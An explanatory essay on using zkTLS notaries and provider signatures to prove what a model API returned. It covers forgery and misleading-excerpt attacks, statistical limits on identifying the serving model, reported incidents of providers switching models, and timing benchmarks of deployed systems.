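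Several notaries could instead share a single session. *Multiparty Notaries for zkTLS*, by the multi-party computation company TACEO, sketches a design in which each notary picks its own secret for the key exchange, and the server receives the sum of the notaries' and the customer's public keys. One honest notary would be enough to detect cheating, and all of them would witness the same answer.

The difficulty with splitting a notary between several parties is speed, because servers usually abandon a handshake that takes longer than 8 to 30 seconds. From published benchmarks, TACEO estimates that seven notaries and a customer on a slow network could do the hashing for a handshake in 3.7 seconds if they had prepared beforehand. Including preparation, the hashing would take over four minutes and use 4.6 gigabytes of data, although TACEO expects a newer circuit to reduce this. Nobody had built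 the system when TACEO described it, and TLSNotary says that splitting a notary in this way isn't yet practical.

Some blockchain projects also discourage cheating by requiring notaries to put up a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave. TLSNotary gives Opacity Labs as an example. This works only if the deposit is worth more than a false attestation would earn and someone catches the notary. Catching the notary is hard when a forged transcript looks just like an honest one. The best evidence of a forgery might be the provider's own logs, but the provider is a party to the dispute.

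The notary can also run inside a trusted execution environment. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) illustrates the benefit with the payment service Peer, which moved to Amazon's cloud. Amazon's system releases the signing key only to approved software, so the operator can no longer sign false statements at will. A forger would have to compromise Amazon's keys or break its hardware isolation. However, Peer's software also reads the user's login details inside Amazon's machine, which TLSNotary considers a step backwards for privacy. TLSNotary proposes running an ordinary zkTLS verifier there instead, so that the user's secrets never leave her device.

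The reader then has to trust Amazon, which a court or government could order to misuse its key in secret. The reader also needs to know what the approved software does. The hardware reports only a hash of the software, which means little unless someone has published the source code and others can build it and get the same hash. Amazon also sells access to AI models, so a notary that checks one of Amazon's own model APIs should run on somebody else's hardware.

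### The network in proxy mode

A proxy verifier, like a notary in MPC-TLS, must have an honest operator. It also requires a network where no accomplice of the prover can swap in a forged answer.

According to Zhang and colleagues, who designed a proxy variant of DECO, the verifier is vulnerable after the handshake. During the handshake, the server signs a fresh random number, so the verifier can tell that it has reached the holder of the domain's key. Afterwards, the verifier has only network-level signs, such as the server's internet address, that the data still comes from the same place. An accomplice can do harm only by changing the data, not by merely listening.

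They suggest placing verifiers in several parts of the world, so that an attacker would have to hijack several routes. They also note that records of such hijacks often come to light later. If someone is found to have diverted the provider's traffic on the morning of 1 December, for example, readers should discount proxy-mode transcripts from that morning. TLSNotary adds that some websites block connections from data centres. Verifiers can avoid the block by using a home internet connection, but that puts one more party on the route.

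Another attack needs no accomplice. *Proxying Is Enough*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, studies a simpler proxy design in which the prover hands over a key and the verifier uses it to decrypt the recorded response. With AES-GCM, someone can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to one message under the real key and to a different message under another key. The prover would have to make the server send exactly that ciphertext, so she needs control over what the server sends. In the paper's example, she changes her bank balance to 10 and then produces a false proof that it is 1,000.

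Customers of a model API have unusual influence over what the server sends, since they can ask the model to repeat a text. But Luo and colleagues prove that the attack fails against HTTPS, the protocol that model APIs use. Each response begins with headers that vary, and a forger has almost no chance of getting well-formed headers under both keys. TLSNotary's proxy mode also prevents the attack, by making the prover show that her keys came from the recorded handshake.

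### How true excerpts can mislead

A prover who may choose which parts of the transcript to reveal can also deceive readers without forging anything, by quoting the server out of context. Zhang and colleagues call this a context-integrity attack. In their example, Bob wants to prove that his bank balance is $5,000 when it is lower. He sends customer service a message containing the text `"balance": $5000`, opens his list of pending messages in the same session, and reveals only the part of the bank's response that repeats his text.

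Model APIs are an easy target for this trick, because customers write much of what goes in and can dictate much of what comes out. Suppose the customer wants to make heron-large look ignorant. She adds a system message, which is a standing instruction that the model reads before the question:

```
{
  "model": "heron-large",
  "instructions": "Say that the Tay Bridge never collapsed.",
  "input": "In which year did the Tay Bridge collapse?"
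}
```

The model replies, "The Tay Bridge never collapsed." The prover reveals the question, the answer and both `model` fields, but hides the `instructions` line. Every byte she shows is genuine, and the notary did nothing wrong. The reader can see that part of the request is hidden, but the prover can claim it was private account data.

DECO has a rule against a similar trick with web addresses. A request such as `?stock=ABC&key=123` uses `&` and `=` to separate its parameters, so a prover who hides text must prove that it contains neither character. Otherwise, hidden text that seems to be one value could include an extra parameter.

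For a model API, the corresponding rule is to hide only the credential. In the sample request, the API key is in the `Authorization` line, outside the JSON, so the customer need not hide anything in the JSON. The hidden text must not contain a line break, which could start another header. The server answered the call, so the hidden text must contain a valid key, and checking that it is exactly as long as the provider's keys rules out anything else.

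A reader can also check for a hidden instruction by counting the tokens in the visible prompt and comparing the result with the provider's reported input count, which is 12 in the sample response. A hidden instruction would normally raise the reported count, although some providers add text of their own, which can also raise it.

The response offers a different opportunity. Suppose the customer paid for heron-large, received it, and wants to accuse the provider of serving the cheaper heron-mini. She asks the model to write out a line of JSON, and the response contains these two fields:

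```
"model": "heron-large-2026-08-14",
"output": "\"model\": \"heron-mini-2026-08-14\""
```

The first line is the provider's real statement. The second contains text that the model wrote at her request. JSON puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside a piece of text, so that software won't mistake it for the end of the text. Those backslashes would give her away, but if she has committed to every byte separately, she can hide them one at a time:

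```
█"model█": █"heron-mini-2026-08-14█"
```

If a program displays the revealed text without marking the gaps, the reader will see a `model` field that appears intact. The prover couldn't create this appearance with TLSNotary's default commitments, because they treat the whole `output` value as one piece. But the prover chooses how to commit, so the reader can't rely on the default.

Checking for backslashes isn't enough either, because some APIs let customers attach labels to a request and return those labels in the response. A customer could attach a label called `model` and get back `"metadata": {"model": "heron-mini-2026-08-14"}`. The `model` field here is properly formed and has no backslashes, but the customer chose its value.

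DECO solves this by checking where the field sits in the structure of the response. A JSON response is a tree, with the outermost object as the root and each field as a branch. The verifier chooses a path from the root in advance, and the revealed text has context integrity only if it forms a complete branch at the end of that path. For the model identifier, the path leads from the outermost object straight to `model`. The label fails because its path goes through `metadata`, and the generated text fails because it is only part of the `output` value.

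Zhang and colleagues show that the reader doesn't always need the whole response to check a field's position. A key should appear only once within a JSON object, so seeing everything from the opening brace to the end of the field is enough. In the sample response, only the `id` and the `created` time come before `model`, and the customer has little reason to hide either. To judge the answer, though, the reader needs all of `output`, since hiding one word such as "not" could reverse its meaning.

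### What a reader should check

A reader who receives a notarised transcript of a model API call can guard against these tricks by checking that:

1. The notary is independent of both sides, and its public key comes from a source other than the prover.
2. The domain matches the provider's documentation, and the certificate was valid for that domain when the session took place.
3. The request is complete, and the only gap is the credential.
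4. The response is complete, and the `model` field is at the top level of the JSON.
5. The transcript includes every request and response in the session, and the request doesn't refer to an earlier conversation stored on the server. If it does, the customer should notarise and reveal that conversation too.

These checks can't reveal which other sessions the customer chose not to publish, but they make it hard for her to mislead anyone about this one. They also put little burden on her, because the response contains no API key and TLSNotary has a faster method for provers willing to reveal all of it. According to TLSNotary, the prover can give the verifier the key for the server's messages instead of proving the text in zero knowledge, and the length of the response then hardly affects how long she waits. TLS uses a different key for the customer's messages, so her API key stays hidden.

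## Why does the proof stop at the provider's word about the model?

A reader who has made all these checks still has only the provider's word that heron-large wrote the answer. Better cryptography can't fix this, because the server can put any name in the `model` field before it encrypts the response.

Suppose an honest provider runs heron-large and writes `heron-large-2026-08-14` in its response. A dishonest version of the same provider runs the cheaper heron-mini but uses the same label, domain, certificate and server software. If a customer asks about the Tay Bridge and both models answer, "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879," the two servers can send exactly the same JSON. The handshake contains random numbers, but the server picks them in the same way whichever model it runs.

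Any check on a single transcript must treat identical transcripts the same way. If an honest provider and a dishonest one produce identical transcripts, a reader must either accept both or reject both, including the honest provider's. Adding more notaries doesn't help, since they would all vouch for the same bytes.

The argument covers every text $y$ that both models can produce, which is nearly every text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server draws one at random. Some servers first discard the least likely tokens. Anthropic, for example, says in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it typically keeps only the likeliest tokens that together account for 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. With such a cut-off, an answer could contain a token that heron-large would never have produced, which would disprove the label. But to detect this, the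 reader would need to know heron-large's probabilities and the exact cut-off, and the maker of a closed model usually keeps the full probabilities private. Proving the label from the text would be harder still, because it would require an answer that no cheaper model could have written.

### What one answer can show

A single answer can still be evidence about the model, even if it isn't proof. Suppose there are only two possibilities: heron-large (X) wrote the answer, or heron-mini (Y) did. By Bayes' rule, the reader should update the odds like this:

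$$\frac{P(X \mid y)}{P(Y \mid y)} = \frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} \times \frac{P_X(y \mid \text{prompt})}{P_Y(y \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely X was than Y to write this exact text. Here are some invented figures for a reader who starts out 90 per cent confident in the label, which is odds of 9 to 1:

| Answer | Chance under heron-large | Chance under heron-mini | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
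|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879." | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 92% |
| "The Tay Bridge collapsed on 28 December 1879, in a storm." | 10% | 2% | 5 | 98% |
| "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1878." | 0.1% | 5% | 0.02 | 15% |

The plain correct answer is almost no evidence of which model replied. The wrong date is much stronger evidence, because 1878 is the year the bridge opened and a weaker model might confuse the two dates more often. If the suspected substitute were a quantised copy of heron-large, most answers would have a ratio close to 1.

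Notarising the session doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Let $N$ be the event that the transcript passes every check. Whether it passes depends on the bytes and the keys and not on the model, so $P(N \mid y)$ is the same under X and Y and cancels out:

$$\frac{P_X(y \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(N \mid y)}{P_Y(y \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(N \mid y)} = \frac{P_X(y \mid \text{prompt})}{P_Y(y \mid \text{prompt})}$$

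Notarisation lets an outsider use the ratio. Suppose the customer publishes an ordinary log with the answer "1878", and a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she made it up to embarrass the provider. The chance of seeing this log is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 = 0.2008 if the provider runs heron-large, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24 if it runs heron-mini. The ratio is 0.84, and the reader's confidence in the label falls from 90 per cent to 88. If a trustworthy notary has notarised the transcript, the reader can rule out forgery and use the full ratio of 0.02, which lowers confidence to 15 per cent.

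Even then, the customer may have asked fifty times and published only the worst answer. The chance of getting "1878" at least once in fifty tries is about 5 per cent with heron-large and 92 per cent with heron-mini. The ratio against the label is then 19 to 1 instead of 50 to 1, so the reader's confidence in it should fall only to 32 per cent.

A provider can weaken the evidence further by substituting only some of the time, which Cai and colleagues call randomised substitution. If it sends a share $p$ of requests to heron-large and the rest to heron-mini, the chance of an answer is

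$$p \, P_X(y \mid \text{prompt}) + (1-p) \, P_Y(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

If a provider sends each request to the right model with probability $p$, the chance of getting any particular answer is at least $p$ times the chance under an honest provider. A single answer can therefore favour honesty by a ratio of at most $1/p$, which is 1.25 when $p$ is 80 per cent. Tests over many responses can give stronger evidence.

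### Other clues in the session

Asking the model what it is doesn't solve the problem, because its reply is just more text. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about size or quantisation, they answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave three of the models a system message saying that they were LLaMA, from Meta. The models usually repeated this claim, although some occasionally contradicted it. A dishonest provider could add such a message to every request.

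Some APIs also return a backend fingerprint, a string that identifies the server's configuration. The provider's software writes this string, just as it writes the `model` field, and could copy it from an honest server. The same is true of anything in the response's headers. These fields are still useful for catching mistakes and careless lies, since a provider that switches models by accident, or lies about the model carelessly, may leave them inconsistent.

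A reader can check the token counts, but a correct count doesn't prove which model answered. Models from different families usually split text into tokens differently, so if a provider served a Mistral model as a Llama, the reported number of input tokens might be wrong. But the provider could run the Llama tokeniser, a small program that needs little compute, and report its count instead. Models in the same family often share a tokeniser, so a quantised copy would normally give the right count anyway.

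A provider could also give each model its own domain, such as `heron-large.provider.example`, with its own certificate. The model's name would then be in the certificate, where a customer couldn't fake it by hiding parts of the JSON. But the provider could point that name at servers running heron-mini, and the certificate would still be valid.

A provider can delay a model's answer but can't send it before the model has written it. If a long answer arrives faster than heron-large could have produced it, the label is probably false. To use this test, the reader has to know how fast heron-large can run on the provider's best hardware and account for the delays MPC-TLS adds. An answer that arrives at the expected speed is only weak evidence that the label is true, because a provider could easily slow heron-mini down to match.

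The provider's reputation is often better evidence than any of these fields. A large first-party provider has a lot to lose if it sells one model under another's name, and many of its employees would have to keep the substitution secret. The formula accounts for reputation in the prior odds. After seeing the wrong date, a reader who started at 99 to 1 in favour of such a provider would still be 66 per cent confident in the label, while a reader who gave an unknown host even odds would be only 2 per cent confident.

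Legal liability also discourages lying, and a notarised transcript makes it easier to prove what the provider told the customer. But to win a claim for fraud or breach of contract, the customer would still need other evidence that the statement was false, such as internal logs or an employee's testimony.

### When labels and serving came apart

A first-party provider can also serve something other than what the customer expects without intending to cheat. In the cases reported since 2025, bugs and safety policies caused the changes, and the `model` field showed only some of them.

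In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers were affected much more than others.

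The other two bugs affected how servers picked tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer. The second was a compiler fault that could make a server drop the most likely token.

Anthropic's postmortem does not mention the `model` field, but nothing in its description of the bugs suggests they would have changed it. In the two token-picking bugs, at least, customers were getting the right weights with faulty software around them. A notarised answer with a stray Thai word in it would have been good evidence that something was wrong, but not that the model had been substituted, because a working heron-mini would be as unlikely to produce that word as a working heron-large. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the problem at first, so a provider can label a response in good faith without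 knowing that its servers are malfunctioning.

The same month, OpenAI was switching models deliberately. In a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that the company was testing a system that could switch models mid-chat when the conversation became sensitive or emotional. The system decided message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the switching off and that it wasn't particularly clear when it happened. Turley was describing the ChatGPT app, so this case doesn't show what an API response would have disclosed.

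In February 2026 OpenAI began rerouting some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors rerouted requests when they detected signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity, and that some legitimate work might trigger them too. OpenAI was still adding notices of rerouting to its products, but it said API request logs would show which model had responded.

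In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote that it had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The app hadn't made the switch to another model obvious, but the user turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the `model` field of the server's response. A notarised transcript would have been useful here because the provider's own label was enough to prove that the customer hadn't received the model they asked for.

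Anthropic built a more explicit kind of switching into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Safety classifiers check each request, and API customers can choose to have Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answer blocked requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives a sample response to a request for `claude-fable-5`. Its `model` field contains `claude-opus-4-8`, and its `usage.iterations` field records that Fable wrote no tokens and Opus wrote 264.

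Even when the provider reports the model truthfully, the `model` field can't always show which model wrote which part of an answer. If the classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, Opus continues from the partial text, and the `model` field of the finished response contains only Opus's name. A separate `fallback` block marks where the change happened. Later turns in the same conversation may go straight to Opus without such a block, so Bricken and colleagues recommend relying on `usage.iterations`.

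The same release also included changes that Anthropic said users wouldn't see. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card (a report on the model's abilities and safety), which described limits on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests rather than fall back to another model. It would do this through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors (which alter the model's internal activity as it runs) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains a small number of weights, often added ones). The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

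Anthropic wasn't switching to another named model, so the `model` field would presumably still have contained `claude-fable-5`. Whether that label would have been accurate depends on the method, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while changing the prompt or steering the model does not. In either case, the customer would have received a deliberately weakened answer, and a notarised transcript would have looked ordinary.

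The policy lasted only a day or two. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics called it "secret sabotage" and that an Anthropic spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a later post, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, whereas the company could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them sooner. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that on 11 June the company replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

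By late 2026 the Claude apps labelled each fallback answer with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. API customers who hadn't set up a fallback were told that the request had been stopped. OpenAI's API returned an error when it blocked a request on cybersecurity grounds. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the model behind a cyber alias can change and depends on the customer's access, so two customers who request the same alias may get different models.

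Model identifiers are product names, and they don't always correspond one-to-one with sets of weights. For example, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Even if a reader could prove that those weights had run, they wouldn't know which product had answered.

### Would the provider's own signature go further?

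If the provider signed its responses, the customer couldn't forge the signature, so no notary would have to watch the session. Two proposals from 2026 work out how to do this for model APIs.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) adds a signed object to the JSON response. The customer requests it by including `"attestation": true`, and can also send a nonce (a random value for one-time use) to make old signatures harder to reuse. The signer, which may be the provider or a gateway, puts the request and response into a standard form so that spacing and field order don't affect the hashes. It then hashes each one and signs the two hashes together. The response hash covers the `model` field along with the answer.

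Many APIs stream an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. For these, AEX chains the hashes together. If $H_i$ is the hash of piece $i$ and its position, the chain is

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings and $h_0$ depends on the request. Changing, removing or reordering any piece would change the final value, which the signer signs. AEX also lets trusted intermediaries sign receipts for their changes, so a customer can see, for instance, that a gateway rewrote the prompt.

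Checking a simple response took little computing time in Guan's prototype, with a median of about half a millisecond. That test ran on one machine with a simulated provider, so it is weak evidence of how AEX would perform on a real API.

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, takes a similar approach modelled on the systems that authenticate email. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that writes internet standards. For the sample call, the provider would sign something like this:

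```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry: provider.example.entry
selector: key-1
alg: ed25519
model: heron-large-2026-08-14
provider: provider.example
exchange-id: [random value chosen by the customer]
request-digest: sha-256=[hash of the request body]
signed-at: 2026-12-01T09:30:02Z
content-length: [length of the response in bytes]

[the response, byte for byte]
```

The `request-digest` line links the answer to the request. It covers only the request body, so the customer can publish everything needed to check the seal without revealing her API key. A separate signed register lists each provider's public keys, the models it serves and the addresses it serves them from. The provider also publishes a hash of its keys in its own DNS records, so whoever runs the register can't replace them unnoticed.

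To stop providers from signing only the answers that suit them, the draft lets them declare that they sign every response. Once a provider declares this, a missing seal counts as a failure.

If the customer uses a reseller, a notarised session proves only what the reseller sent, but a provider's signature remains valid when the reseller passes it on. Suppose a customer asks for heron-large and the reseller sends the request to heron-mini to save money. The reseller can't forge the provider's signature on a response that names heron-large. It can pass on the real signed response, which names heron-mini, or remove the signature, which would be suspicious if the provider signs everything.

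| | Notarised transcript | Provider's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have to cooperate? | No | Yes |
| What the customer must do | Bring a verifier into the session | Save the signed response and her request |
| Whom the reader must trust | The notary | Whoever vouches for the provider's public key |
| What it proves about a reseller's answer | What the reseller sent | What the provider sent, if the reseller passes on the signature |
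| Can the customer hide part of the response? | Yes | Not without extra cryptography |
| Does it prove which weights ran? | No | No |

Guan and Flores both say that their systems don't prove which model ran. Flores writes that a seal is "not evidence that the named model actually performed the computation". The dishonest version of the provider can sign `heron-large-2026-08-14` as easily as it can write it, so the argument about the two versions still applies and the likelihood ratio stays the same. Guan allows for trusted hardware to do the signing, and that hardware could supply separate evidence about the software.

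A signature does make it harder for the provider to disown a false label. If an employee later reveals that heron-mini was answering requests for heron-large, the provider can't accuse the customer of editing the `model` field or a notary of helping her, because the provider's own key signed the claim. The label has to be specific, though, so Flores recommends a separate identifier for each fixed set of weights. If a provider signs a name that covers several variants, the signature proves only that the provider claimed to have used one of them.

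The provider could still disown a response by claiming that somebody stole its key. Under Flores's rules, a report of a stolen key invalidates every seal made with it, including old ones, because a thief could backdate a signature. An outsider can't tell whether such a report is true. Flores suggests that customers save the register as it stood when they received the response, and says that a public log of past registers could make false reports harder to use. A notarised transcript would also help, because the provider can't cancel the notary's signature.

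For now, the main obstacle is that providers have to take part. In August 2026 Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses, and no production register existed. Signing would require little computing, but it would give customers lasting evidence against the provider.

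## What happened when people notarised model responses?

Providers don't yet sign their responses, so anyone who wants evidence of a response that they can show to others has to collect it without the provider's help. The groups that have tried this mostly distrusted somebody other than the provider, such as a volunteer who passes on questions or the operator of an AI agent (a program in which a model makes decisions and acts on them through other services). Proof that a response came from the provider is nearly enough for that purpose, but some of these groups describe their proofs as if they also showed which model answered.

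### Volunteers under audit

*ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use ChatGPT or Claude without revealing one's identity to the provider. A volunteer installs a browser extension and logs in to the chatbot. A central server, the broker, puts users in touch with volunteers. A user sends the volunteer a question through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses. The extension types the question into the chatbot's website and sends back the answer.

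A volunteer could make up an answer or plant something malicious in it. The broker therefore mixes in test questions, about four to six before a volunteer reaches the chatbot's hourly limit. It takes them from sites such as Reddit and from collections of real prompts, and a language model rewrites them so that volunteers can't find them online. After getting the answer, the broker may demand a TLSNotary proof of the chat. The volunteer hides the login details, and the broker compares the revealed question and answer with its own copies. It also checks the structure of the JSON to guard against misleading excerpts.

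The web address in the notarised request contains the conversation's ID, which suggests that the volunteer fetches the saved conversation afterwards instead of notarising the answer as the model writes it. A volunteer who made up the answer can't easily cover up the lie at that stage, because the chatbot is unlikely to produce the same wording. If a volunteer invents one answer in ten and can't recognise the tests, each audit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, and twenty audits together have an 88 per cent chance.

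The researchers timed ten audits with ChatGPT at each of several distances from the notary:

| Distance from the notary | Mean time | Slowest audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km or less | 101.8 s | 104 s |
| 120 km | 107.0 s | 113 s |
| 200 km | 111.6 s | 116 s |
| 555 km | 129.2 s | 131 s |
| 800 km | 130.2 s | 131 s |
| More than 800 km | Timed out | – |

An ordinary question took about 15 seconds from start to finish, so proving every answer would have made the system too slow. Only the broker can demand a proof, and users who suspect a bad answer can only vote it down. The 15-second figure comes from alpha.5, a TLSNotary release from early 2024, and later versions are much faster.

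Pham and colleagues use a successful audit to support only the claim that ChatGPT's server returned this conversation at about this time. They audit the volunteer's integrity, but consider the chatbot's integrity hard to verify unless the provider cooperates. They expect providers to be reasonably honest to protect their reputations, but they also consider a provider that recognises volunteers and alters its answers to them, for example by adding a hidden watermark. Those answers would pass the audit because the server did send them.

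### A proof of Cloudflare's log

In 2025 developers could choose between several add-ons for ElizaOS, a toolkit for building AI agents, that promised "verifiable" or "verified" inference (running a trained model to get an answer). None of the three add-ons described here provides evidence about the model's computation, despite the name.

Opacity, the company that makes notaries put up deposits, supplied the first. ElizaOS sets out the steps:

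1. The agent sends its prompt to Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers.
2. Cloudflare forwards the prompt to OpenAI and receives the answer.
3. Cloudflare saves the answer in a log and returns it to the agent.
4. The agent asks Opacity for a proof.
5. Opacity fetches the log entry from Cloudflare over MPC-TLS and gives the agent a proof of it.

MPC-TLS covers only the last step, so "verifiable inference" here proves only that Cloudflare's server returned a log entry containing this text. The reader must still trust Cloudflare that the answer came from OpenAI, and trust OpenAI about which model wrote it.

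According to ElizaOS, developers can use the add-on to ensure that nobody has tampered with the responses. The proof can rule out tampering by the agent's operator, provided the operator can't edit the log, but it can't rule out tampering by Cloudflare. Cloudflare has little reason to falsify an agent's log, so this may not matter much in practice. The operator's control over the set-up is a bigger worry, because the sample code lets a developer replace the default endpoint (the web address that receives the request). A reader should therefore check that the log entry concerns a request to OpenAI and not to the developer's own server.

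The sample settings also point to a prover at an Opacity demonstration address. If Opacity also supplied the notary, the notary wouldn't be independent of the prover.

### A direct call, and a call from sealed hardware

The second add-on, from the company Primus Labs, connects to OpenAI's API directly, without going through Cloudflare, in either MPC or proxy mode. The developer specifies the field to prove by its path in the JSON, so a false `model` field planted inside the answer can't pass for the real one. However, if the path leads only to the answer, the proof leaves out the provider's model identifier and doesn't support even the label claim.

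ElizaOS, which now lists the add-on as unmaintained, describes it as a way to "fully verify agent activities". In *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK*, a talk at the Real World Crypto conference, Primus researcher Xie (2025) was more careful and listed trust in the server as an assumption of both modes. For a model API, that means trusting the provider to report truthfully which model answered.

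The add-on's instructions also show why readers should check the domain. The sample code sends the request and the customer's API key to `api.openapi.com`, presumably a misprint for `api.openai.com`.

The company's documentation is more exact. Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution* explains that a proof shows the agent made a particular request and the server returned a particular response. It proposes that agents prove each step their rules require, such as checking a price before a trade. Somebody could then confirm that an agent had consulted a language model instead of returning a fixed reply. But the agent might still ignore the model's answer. If the model answered "sell" and the agent bought, the proof of the API call would still be valid, so the checker also has to compare the answer with the trade.

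The third add-on uses hardware instead of a notary. ElizaOS's *Verified Inference* uses a service from a company called Galadriel. A program inside a trusted execution environment sends the prompt to OpenAI and returns the answer with a proof, which it also posts to the Solana blockchain. The hardware can show which program made the call, which is good evidence that the agent's operator didn't edit the answer on its way back. It can't show which model answered, because the model runs on OpenAI's machines, outside the trusted environment.

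ElizaOS nevertheless says that the service proves an agent's "thoughts and outputs are free from human control". This goes well beyond the evidence, even if OpenAI is honest, because the operator still writes the agent's prompts. The service also accepts models that the operator has fine-tuned, so they could train one to give whatever answer they wanted.

### Notarising a trading agent

*VET Your Agent* tested notarisation on model APIs more thoroughly. The researchers also distrusted the agent's operator and assumed the API was honest. They built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that gets each decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 and publishes it with a proof of the call. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with TLSNotary and 4.2 seconds when a trusted execution environment relayed the call instead. The researchers accepted TLSNotary's extra delay because the relay would have handled the API key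 and prompts in plaintext.

Each proof supports the claim that Anthropic's API returned this decision in reply to this prompt. The operator could still send the same prompt several times and act on the answer they liked best. The researchers acknowledge that an operator can choose which outputs to reveal.

They also timed conversations with five models, using questions of 500 bytes and answers of about a kilobyte:

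| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The notarised times seem to leave out the initial setup, since a single call to Ministral 3B took 2.7 seconds in total. The GPT-4o calls went through a company called RedPill, so a proof of one of those calls would show what RedPill sent, not what OpenAI sent.

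*VET Your Agent* describes the overhead as typically less than three times the duration of a direct call. In a 32-message conversation with Haiku, the average message took a little over four seconds, which is within that limit. But by the 32nd message, four of the five models had exceeded it.

Running the notary inside a trusted execution environment added only about 12 per cent to the total for such a conversation.

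### How long a proof takes

The trading agent ran in a data centre with a connection of 5 gigabits per second. TLSNotary's own benchmarks are a better guide for a customer at home. In August 2025 TLSNotary reported that a session with a 10-kilobyte response took about 5 seconds in an ordinary program and 10 seconds in a browser, on a simulated connection of 200 megabits per second. Two benchmarks from 2026 simulated slower connections, with a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response. The January times come from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* and the May times from TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks*:

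| Connection | MPC-TLS, January 2026 | MPC-TLS, May 2026 | Proxy mode, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 20 Mbit/s | 14.9 s | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G, 30 Mbit/s | 10.8 s | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre, 100 Mbit/s | 4.0 s | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The January and May tests ran on different machines, so the small improvement in MPC-TLS may come from the hardware. In a browser, the May sessions took about a second longer with MPC-TLS and less than half a second longer in proxy mode.

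Most of the wait in MPC-TLS comes before the prover contacts the server, because she first has to upload about 30 megabytes of data for the joint computation. The upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about one second at 1 gigabit per second. Proxy mode skips this step.

Hiding part of a long response also adds time. On the cable connection, TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) measured 14.5 seconds for a fully revealed 51-kilobyte response in MPC-TLS, and 17.4 seconds when the prover hid a single byte. In proxy mode, the times were about 1.6 and 4.6 seconds.

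Provers can also notarise images, which are larger than text. Xie reported that a browser extension using Primus's proxy mode could prove a 200-kilobyte image from ChatGPT within two minutes. A year later, TLSNotary's browser version took 7.3 seconds for 51 kilobytes in proxy mode. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 200-kilobyte image would take about half a minute.

Some services still find these delays too long. TLSNotary quotes the payment service Peer as saying that moving to a trusted execution environment cut the time from about thirty seconds to less than one second.

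### The cost of long prompts

All these benchmarks used short requests, but prompts can be long. TLSNotary has published a projection of how much the prover would upload in MPC-TLS after an upgrade planned for 2025. If she sends $s$ kilobytes to the server and receives $r$, the upload in megabytes is

$$U \approx 25 + 10s + 0.04r$$

For the 1-kilobyte request and 2-kilobyte response in the benchmarks, this projection gives 35 megabytes. The measured figure in May 2026 was about 30 megabytes, so the projection seems roughly right for small requests, but no published measurement confirms it for large ones.

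A 100-kilobyte prompt is about 17,000 words of English, as much as a long report. Here is what the formula gives for that and for two shorter requests, with the time each upload would take on the cable connection:

| Call | Sent | Received | Projected upload | Time at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.5 KB | 1 KB | 30 MB | 12 seconds |
| 32nd message of a conversation | 47 KB | 1 KB | 495 MB | 3.3 minutes |
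| Question about a long report | 100 KB | 10 KB | 1,025 MB | 6.8 minutes |

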